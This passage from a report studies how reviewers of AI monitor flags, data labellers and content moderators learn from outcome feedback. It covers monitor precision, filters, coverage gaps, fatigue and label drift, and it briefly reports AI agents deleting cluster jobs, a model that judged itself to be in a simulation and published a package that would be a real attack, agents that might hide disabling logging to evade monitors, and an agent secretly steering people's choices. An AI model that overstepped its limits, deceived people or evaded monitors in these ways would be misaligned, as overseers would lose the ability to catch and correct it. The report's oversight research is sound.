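Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, meaning the probabilities they gave came closer to how often they were right. In the first phase, when participants gave a 90% chance of a blast, the cell was a blast only about two-thirds of the time. By the final test, that figure had risen to about 77% in the group that saw the cautious probabilities. The other two groups stayed about as overconfident as before. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in every group.

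The cautious group seems to have learned to be less confident in general, rather than which cells to doubt more. This helped because participants had started out overconfident. A cautious AI judge could worsen the calibration of a reviewer who was already too hesitant.

No group kept seeing the true answers in the second phase, so the experiment cannot show whether people learn better or worse from an AI's verdicts than from true answers. It also measured how well participants judged cells, not how much they trusted the AI. But its results give a reason to be cautious about outcome feedback in general, because participants were still very overconfident during 100 trials with true answers. The paper also cites earlier research in which outcome feedback failed to improve the calibration of people's own probability judgements. Reviewers who learn a monitor's precision from outcomes may not learn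 how much to trust their own judgement.

### When the monitor changes

A reviewer's habits can suit one version of a monitor but not the next. Suppose a monitor judges 95% of logging transcripts correctly but only 60% of network transcripts, and the two kinds are equally common. The reviewer has learned to accept its verdicts on logging transcripts and to judge network transcripts alone, getting 85% of those right. Together they are right 90% of the time. An update then raises the monitor's accuracy on network transcripts to 80% but lowers it on logging transcripts to 85%. The monitor's overall accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but a reviewer who keeps the same habits is now right only 85% of the time.

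Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the person using it perform worse if it introduces errors in cases where the person had learned to trust the AI. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Developers can train for compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily, but this may reduce overall accuracy somewhat.

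An update can also fix a fault without reviewers noticing. If reviewers dismiss all network flags unread, they cannot learn from the outcomes of their own escalations that an update has made those flags ten times as precise.

Apart from Holland and Neyedli, few researchers have studied how feedback affects people's trust in automation whose reliability changes. Small changes are hard to notice even when people see every outcome. By the usual statistical test, a person would need about 180 outcomes to tell an aid that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. If developers updated the aid every 50 cases, it would have changed three times by then.

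Telling reviewers about an update to the monitor is much faster than letting them discover its effects. Before the new version goes live, the company could run both versions on the same past transcripts with known outcomes and show reviewers where the two differ. Estimates of how accurate the flags are would have to adjust for how rare each kind of violation is in the real queue, since violations are usually far more common in a collection of known cases.

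Reviewers must then decide how much weight to give the old record. Suppose the old version's precision was 8%, and 4 of the new version's first 100 flags are true. Someone who treats the old record as worth 1,000 outcomes will estimate (80 + 4) / 1,100, or 7.6%. Someone who treats it as worth 50 will estimate (4 + 4) / 150, or 5.3%. The smaller weight is better if the update was major, but it makes the estimate noisier if little has changed. The company's engineers can judge how much the update changed better than its reviewers can.

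An announcement doesn't help when the monitor stays the same but the agents it watches start behaving differently. The company may not know of the change until audits or investigations reveal it, and detecting a fall in precision from 8% to 4% again takes about 300 outcomes.

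## Reviewers of flags raised by AI monitors

No AI company has published a test of how well its staff review flags about its own AI agents, according to Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Evidence on whether outcome feedback would help these reviewers therefore has to come from what companies disclose about their review process and from studies of other tasks.

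### How few flags people read

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues collected figures that companies had reported voluntarily. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged (one in 2,000). At OpenAI, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 internal coding transcripts went to people for review. The figures are hard to compare, partly because Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform.

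Anthropic describes how it reviews flags from AI monitors in *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026), a risk assessment of one of its models. Two monitors, both built on another Claude model, read what agents write and do. A second stage discards common kinds of false flag, and an AI then summarizes the rest and picks out the most concerning actions. The reviewers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be misaligned. They read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate some.

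The document explains how staff respond to an escalated case but doesn't mention telling reviewers how their earlier decisions turned out. Pistillo and colleagues don't report any such feedback at OpenAI either, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Reviewers may still hear about outcomes informally, especially if they work alongside the people who investigate.

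### What the filters leave

The second stage discards 95% of the flags from one of Anthropic's monitors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 flags are true, a precision of 1%, and the second stage keeps 5,000 flags, including 800 true ones. The remaining flags then have a precision of 16%. A reviewer who judged the monitor by these flags would think it 16 times as precise as it is, and would never see the 200 true flags that the second stage discarded.

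The assumption that the filter keeps 80% of true flags comes from a test in which Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four. With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

The 16% figure is the right one for reviewers to learn when deciding whether to escalate, because it describes the cases that reach them, but it would be misleading as a basis for letting the monitor's flags shut agents down automatically. It could also become outdated even if the monitor doesn't change, because Anthropic regularly updates the filters without checking how the updates affect the share of violations that get through.

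Filters also limit the kinds of flags that reviewers can learn about. In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the second-stage filter did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more dangerous behaviour. A reviewer who heard about the deletions later could easily have blamed the monitor for missing them.

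The false flags that reach reviewers are probably harder to judge than average, because the monitor got them wrong and the filter didn't remove them. Reviewers also start from an AI's summary of each case, which may repeat the monitor's mistake. Both points are inferences from how the process works.

### Which outcomes reach reviewers

Even an escalated flag may never get a definite answer. Anthropic's staff report it on an internal messaging system and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention any routine check of the flags that reviewers dismiss.

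To learn what the monitors it uses during training and its automated tests of model behaviour miss, Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on an AI's scores, and found few important misses. Reviewers would need the same kind of audit of the monitors that supply their weekly cases to know how far to trust those monitors when they raise no flag.

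An exchange may also go unflagged because no monitor read it. In April, one monitor read everything that agents using extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) wrote on the most common internal platforms. Elsewhere, it read 5% of extended-thinking outputs with signs of tool use. The other monitor, which also read the instructions agents received, covered 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use. The absence of a flag was therefore almost no evidence that a single exchange outside the common platforms was safe.

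People often review flags quickly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and the company stopped the agent after another two and a half hours. But these figures measure the time to a decision, and it may take longer to establish whether a flag was correct.

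Missed violations can go undiscovered for months. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses incidents during the company's evaluations of its models. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations in April, so the delay is weak evidence about how accurate its monitors are, but it does show that reviewers could believe for months that nothing had gone wrong.

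### When the truth depends on intent

An outcome is less informative when investigators know what an agent did but not why. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a later report by the company, describes another agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because the agent was running outside the monitoring system.

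A complete record would not always settle whether a flag is true. In one incident discussed in Casar's letter, the model Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Two reviewers could agree about every step the model took and still disagree about whether a flag for deliberate sabotage was true.

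Anthropic expects its investigations to catch blatant misalignment but warns that they may miss subtler kinds. A verdict that a flag was false may therefore be less reliable than a verdict that it was true. If investigators confirmed only half of the 90 true flags in the running example and cleared all the false ones, reviewers would be told that the precision was 4.1% when it was actually 8.3%.

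Reviewers may also apply different standards. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), an AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and labelled the same 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Because a model played all three, the experiment cannot show how much human reviewers disagree. But if humans disagree as much, a reviewer's record could depend heavily on whose judgement is treated as correct.

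A company could reduce this problem by reporting two outcomes for each case. One is what the agent did, which investigators can often establish from logs, and the other is why they think the agent did it, clearly labelled as an opinion.

### Whether laboratory lessons carry over

Feedback could work here because a flag is a cue, and people can learn how well a cue predicts the truth. Li and Steyvers' participants needed only 50 outcomes to correct for an overconfident AI, and their task, judging whether an AI was right, was close to what reviewers do. Specialist reviewers would learn at least as well, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. They probably understand base rates better than most participants did, and they can look up past cases instead of relying on memory.

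One reason for doubt is that an AI monitor or summarizer can give a fluent written argument, whereas the cues in many experiments were only numbers or colours. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time, but some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates how many people the agent persuaded. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations with an AI swayed people more than bare hints did. But seeing outcomes made people much less likely to follow a persuasive AI that had always been wrong. So persuasive explanations may make outcome feedback more valuable, as long as reviewers see the outcomes.

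Differences in expertise are another difficulty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. The paper also points out that experts rely too much on AI in work slightly outside their specialty, such as coding in an unfamiliar programming language. Much of the research it draws on concerns people using AI for their own work, so applying these findings to full-time reviewers is an inference.

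If they are right, feedback on a team's average accuracy could mislead its members. In the running example, a reviewer who judges 90% of transcripts correctly can dismiss a flag after finding no violation in the transcript. But if that reviewer knew only the team's average of 80%, they would put the chance of a violation at 2.2%, just above the 2% threshold, and escalate cases needlessly.

### Studies of people checking agents' work

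Studies of people overseeing AI agents suggest that experience alone may not teach them how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked the work of AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

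A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with important effects when they used the usual long record. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that asked its reviewers whether the new display helped could therefore get a misleading answer.

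These two studies examined how people check an agent's work and which displays help them, but not whether people improve after learning which runs contained errors. Participants also had no monitor flags to accept or reject, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about flag review.

Monitors that point to specific evidence might make flags easier to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that look for important choices an agent made without telling the user, such as filling a gap in its instructions with an assumption. The monitor must also locate the evidence so that the user can verify the finding. A reviewer could then resolve some flags and get a kind of outcome feedback without waiting for an investigation. The benchmark measures how well monitors find these choices and locate the evidence, but how much people learn from the results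 is not yet known.

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

### Fatigue

Reviewers who know exactly how far to trust a monitor may still make mistakes because they are tired. Turan modelled this with a simulated reviewer who never errs in the first *C* reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further one. For review number *n*, once *n* is greater than *C*,

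reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)).

If *C* is 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review, and only a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

In the simulation, an AI gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score. Actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest go ahead automatically. Turan labeled 83 of the actions as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

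| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than letting the AI approve the lowest-scoring actions. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that a study of real people is still needed. The result also depends on how quickly they tire. A reviewer who could handle all 125 actions without tiring would catch every dangerous one, so sending them everything would be safest.

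Fatigue is probably not the main problem for Anthropic's reviewers currently. Fifty transcripts a week is about ten per working day for the whole team, although a long transcript takes far more effort to review than a single action. A sudden surge would be different. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week. Reviewers who rushed through them might make the kind of mistakes that Turan's model predicts.

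Outcome feedback could reveal such mistakes without correcting them. A tired reviewer who missed several violations might conclude that they were bad at reading transcripts, when the real problem was that they had too many to read. A company could check for fatigue by comparing each reviewer's accuracy early and late in a shift.

### Approving an agent's requests

Fatigue is also a concern for software developers who use coding agents, which often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

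A high approval rate alone does not show that this has happened. A developer who should refuse 2 out of 100 requests and approves 98 may have refused the right two, or may have refused two at random and approved both dangerous ones.

Developers also see a different selection of outcomes than flag reviewers do. They may see what happens after they approve a request, but they never find out whether a request they refused would have done any harm. Most approvals turn out well, so experience is likely to encourage more approvals. Some harms, such as a leaked password, may go unnoticed, making the approvals that caused them look like successes. These inferences from how selective feedback works suggest that a developer could become too lenient in the same circumstances where a flag reviewer who sees only needless escalations could become too strict.

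### How long a lesson lasts

Companies change their monitors often. In April 2026, both of Anthropic's monitors ran on the model Opus 4.6. By August, one ran on Opus 4.8, according to the blogger's summary. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, so reviewers may now get a different mix of cases.

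Such changes can have large effects. When Anthropic earlier switched one monitor to a version that reasons before giving its verdict, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, although the traffic may also have changed. If the extra flags contained no additional violations, a precision of 8.3% would have fallen to 2.5%.

A reviewer working from memory might not notice a smaller change in the monitor before the next one. Detecting a fall in precision from 8% to 4% takes about 300 outcomes. If five reviewers split 50 transcripts a week and learned the truth about every one, each would need 30 weeks to see that many outcomes, while the team would need six. A company whose monitors change every few months would therefore do better to give reviewers the team's combined record of the monitor than to rely on each reviewer's memory.

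The agents change as well. Anthropic expects investigations of serious incidents to lead to changes in how it trains its models, so when reviewers confirm one kind of violation, that kind may become rarer. In the running example, 80 of the 189 flags about logging were true. If retraining made these violations a tenth as common, about 8 of 117 logging flags would be true, and precision would fall from 42% to 7%. Reviewers would notice a drop that large after learning about a dozen outcomes.

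They could easily misinterpret it, though, because the same drop would occur if the agents switched off logging as often as before but hid it better, so that the monitor caught only a tenth as many cases. Because of this risk, Anthropic modified a monitor used in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Reviewers would see 8 true flags and 109 false ones in both situations, but the monitor would have missed about one violation if the agents had switched off logging less often, and about 81 if they had become better at hiding it. Reviewers could tell the two situations apart only if the company also audited unflagged transcripts.

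## Labellers and content moderators who see an AI's judgement

People who label data could often find out within seconds whether an AI's judgement was right, whereas reviewers of AI agents may wait weeks to learn whether a flag was true, or never learn. A labeller assigns items to categories, such as "hateful" or "accurate", and companies use the labels to train and test AI systems, including monitors. Many labellers now start from a language model's draft label and accept or correct it, much as a reviewer accepts or dismisses a flag.

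### Why labelling suits outcome feedback

Labellers judge many short items, and the categories are usually more balanced than in agent monitoring, so labellers often see both right and wrong AI labels. Companies also tend to have agreed answers for some items, and software can show these answers as soon as the labeller has decided.

Suppose a labeller believes that 90% of an AI's draft labels are right, but the true figure is 80%. Detecting the difference takes about 85 outcomes, by the formula used earlier for a monitor's precision. At 54 seconds per item, the labeller would get that many in 77 minutes if every item has a known answer, or in about 13 hours if one in ten does. The transcript reviewers in the earlier example needed six weeks to notice a change in their monitor.

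This advantage disappears when labels are subjective. If three of five people call a post hateful, the majority view can be used as the outcome, but no fact shows that the other two were wrong. Feedback based on the majority view, like feedback based on a senior reviewer's opinions, would teach labellers to predict those views rather than to assess whether the AI's judgement was sound.

Recent experiments on AI-assisted labelling have made little use of the advantage, even where it exists. None of the experiments described below compared people who learned the outcomes with people who did not.

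### Whether corrected labels drift towards the model's

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested AI-drafted labels with 410 online workers. In the main task, five people read each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some worked without AI suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or already highlighted on the form. The researchers accepted a label if at least three of the five people chose it.

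The labels of people who worked alone included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions, compared with between 81% and 87% for people who saw the suggestions. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19 when GPT-4's suggestions appeared as text. People did not work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. The researchers describe no outcome feedback.

Some of this drift may have improved the labels, because suggestions can help people notice things they overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their speakers, the model found some examples that human annotators had missed. But the themes in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had no agreed answers, so nobody can tell how much of the drift came from people correcting their mistakes and how much from deferring to the AI.

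People also miss a model's errors on tasks that have a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. The first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for others. Four of the remaining seven were wrong for everyone.

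Seeing three early errors did not meaningfully change how well people checked the other figures. Many may not have realized the early figures were wrong, since the researchers describe no outcome feedback during the task, and participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the task's definitions. Jones and colleagues likewise found that an AI's record had no detectable effect on people who did not see outcomes. Three errors may also be too few to change anyone's mind.

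Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than the early errors. Those who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more of its mistakes. Participants also rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value after each rejection. A reviewer who must write a report for every escalation might likewise escalate less because of the extra work, however well they know the monitor's precision.

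### Which kinds of help lead raters to over-rely

Google DeepMind has studied this question as part of its work on "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

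People were still more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, judging 71.3% of them correctly compared with the AI's 60.5%. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI produced about 30 more correct verdicts than using the AI alone and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine forms of AI help on the harder sentences, with about 72 people in each group. The table shows how often individual raters were right in three of the groups. The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row.

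| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the risk that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation will always defer to the AI.

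Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. For flag review, this suggests showing the relevant lines of a transcript before, or instead of, the monitor's argument. Quotations alone did better overall than quotations with reasoning and a verdict, but that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that adding the reasoning and verdict caused over-reliance.

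Raters got immediate feedback on a comprehension quiz before they started, but not on the sentences they judged. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance. Raters still seem to have improved with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%, although some of the rise could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

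By then, the quotations no longer helped with the harder sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, made raters less accurate. A person's reliance on an AI can therefore become outdated because their own judgement has improved, even if the AI never changes.

### AI critics of code

OpenAI had earlier tried AI help on a much slower kind of judgement. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors received its comments as a draft review, which they could edit, cut or add to. Their reviews covered serious problems more fully than those of contractors working alone, but also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, so some of CriticGPT's false flags got past them. CriticGPT's own reviews contained even more.

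The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some people may also have accepted mistaken criticism.

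McAleese and colleagues describe no outcome feedback for the contractors who wrote reviews. Such feedback would have been easy to provide for part of the work, because other contractors had deliberately inserted bugs into the code and recorded them.

OpenAI has since put a more capable AI code reviewer into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it checks every proposed change to the company's code. They accepted some additional missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many.

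Their rule is that the expected benefit of a comment should exceed its expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the comment is correct, *S* what a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the additional harm from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* is above zero, which means that

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

If a correct comment saves ten hours, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another half hour, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 9.5% chance of being correct. Unlike the earlier threshold for escalation, this one includes checking time.

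Developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI's comments. This figure measures compliance, not accuracy, since a developer might make a needless change because the AI suggested it. Bugs that surface later are better evidence, and Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need fixing afterwards. These bugs give developers some outcome feedback, but the researchers did not test whether it affects how much developers trust the AI. The researchers call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

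### Following an adviser's reputation

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) studied how people choose whose advice to follow when they cannot check it. They asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate how much of each of 30 news articles a person had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. After each estimate, students saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own.

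The researchers scored accuracy as 100% minus the size of the error in percentage points, so someone who always answered 50% would have scored 60%. GPT-4's advice averaged 72.1% and the students' advice 71.9%. Yet participants gave GPT-4's advice a weight of 0.59 and the students' advice 0.33, on the same weight-of-advice scale as in the speed-dating experiments.

In further sessions in 2025, other students gave linguistics experts' advice a weight of 0.55 and GPT-4's advice a weight of 0.51, although the experts' advice was slightly less accurate, at 69%. The experts had no financial incentive to be accurate, but the students did not know that.

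Participants did not learn the true answer between rounds. Their estimates improved over the 30 rounds, but there was no sign that they learned how much to rely on advice. They did give somewhat more weight to better advice, so they could partly judge its quality from the article. Good advice mainly improved the estimates of those who followed it closely. Outcome feedback might have corrected the excessive trust in the experts, but a difference of three points would have been hard to notice in 30 rounds.

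### What moderators learn from appeals

Content moderators judge many short posts, as labellers do, but harmful posts are a small minority and many AI flags are false. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that AI models' low precision came mainly from posts that were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group, which made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets the models scored as most hateful. A hurried moderator could easily make the same mistake, so feedback should count such posts separately.

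Moderators can get real outcome feedback from appeals. EU law lets users challenge decisions that restrict their posts or accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that, in two years, users appealed 165 million such decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

The 30% covers only decisions that users chose to appeal, so it is not the platforms' overall error rate. If people whose posts were wrongly restricted are three times as likely to appeal as everyone else, and platforms judge every appeal correctly, a reversal rate of 30% means only 12.5% of the original decisions were wrong. Moderators who treated 30% as the error rate would become too reluctant to remove posts.

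Many reversed decisions may not have been made by a moderator. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms in *Trading nuance for scale?* and found that software had enforced the vast majority automatically. A platform would have to separate automated decisions from human ones before it could tell moderators how accurate they had been.

People can also appeal a platform's decision to leave a post up. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* explains that independent bodies can review those decisions too. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints of all kinds between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Courthouse News. It repeatedly found that platforms had wrongly left up hateful posts and wrongly deleted legitimate ones. But 24,000 complaints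 in a year is very few compared with 165 million appeals in two years.

Someone whose post is deleted has a reason to complain, while someone who sees a hateful post may scroll past. Suppose a moderator wrongly removes 60 posts and wrongly leaves up 60 harmful ones. If half of the wrongful removals lead to a successful appeal but only 5% of the harmful posts left up lead to a successful complaint, the moderator will learn of 30 wrongful removals and 3 harmful posts left up. Judging by this feedback, wrongful removals would seem ten times as common as the other mistake, even though the moderator made both equally often.

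This selective feedback could make moderators too lenient even if every appeal verdict is correct. Platforms could correct the imbalance by auditing a random sample of the posts that moderators leave up.

### When corrected labels become the standard

A labeller's over-reliance does more damage when a company uses the corrected labels to train and test the next monitor. The monitor learns the errors the labeller accepted, and the test counts those errors as correct. The next labellers start from the new monitor's drafts, so the same errors can survive another round.

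The size of the problem depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of the AI's draft labels that are right, *u* the share of wrong drafts that labellers accept and *o* the share of right drafts that they mistakenly change. For a yes-or-no label,

AI's measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*u*

accuracy of the corrected labels = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *u*).

Suppose 80% of an AI's draft labels are right, and labellers accept 60% of the wrong ones and change 5% of the right ones. The corrected labels are then 84% accurate. Measured against them, the AI appears to be 88% accurate rather than 80%. A perfect new monitor would score only 84% on the same test, so the company would conclude that the old one was better.

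Outcome feedback based on these labels would make over-reliance worse. In 1,000 items, the AI would make 200 errors and labellers would accept 120 of them. Someone who later rejected all 200 would be right every time, but the feedback would count 120 of those rejections as wrong. The cell-labelling experiment also replaced true answers with an AI's, but its participants knew this, whereas these labellers would think they were seeing the true answers.

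Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation directly. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 answers, on the same quotes, scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

Checking whether labellers agree will not reveal the problem. If two people correct the same drafts as in the example, they will agree on about 83% of items, compared with 73% for two equally accurate people whose errors are unrelated. Jacob Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can exaggerate quality for this reason, and cite research finding that errors in corrected drafts are more systematic than those in purely human labels. A majority vote can remove random errors, but not errors that most labellers have copied from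 the same AI.

Researchers who try labelling without an AI's answers may go back to using them. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's labels for sentiment and emotion in 40 texts, and agreed with it and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. They then tried labelling without seeing the model's answers, but returned to correcting its drafts for the next 160 texts.

### Independent labels and what they cost

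A company can get labels that the AI hasn't influenced by having two people label a sample of items without seeing the AI's answers or each other's. A third person settles disagreements. If each labeller is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the first two will agree on 68% of yes-or-no items, and 94% of those agreed labels will be right. The third person judges the other 32%, which adds 16% to the work.

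The time required depends on the task. The table uses the times for unaided work from the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and McAleese and colleagues. It does not include the third person's time.

| Task | Time per judgement | Hours for two people to judge 1,000 items each |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing themes for a quote | 54 seconds | 30 in total |
| Checking a sentence's accuracy | 2.4 minutes | 79 in total |
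| Writing a review of code | about 50 minutes | about 1,670 in total |

The independent sample needs only about 700 randomly chosen items to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within 3 percentage points. Two people could label 700 quotes in about 21 hours. Correcting drafts for 10,000 quotes would take about 184 hours at the fastest rate Schroeder and colleagues measured with suggestions, so the sample would add about 11% to that time. The company could also use the sample's labels for outcome feedback by later mixing those items into other labellers' ordinary work.

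Another option is to hide the AI's answer until the labeller has made a first judgement, as *WhoSaidIt* does. Labellers can then use the AI to catch their own omissions, while the company keeps their first judgements as an independent record. The company can also calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance scores. But it must test its monitor against the first judgements, because the revised ones may have drifted towards the AI's.

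Labellers who don't see the AI's answers can still make the same errors as the AI, such as labelling crude language as hate speech. Specialist labellers would help with such cases but cost more. Rare categories also need a much larger sample, or one weighted towards riskier items, like the audits described earlier.
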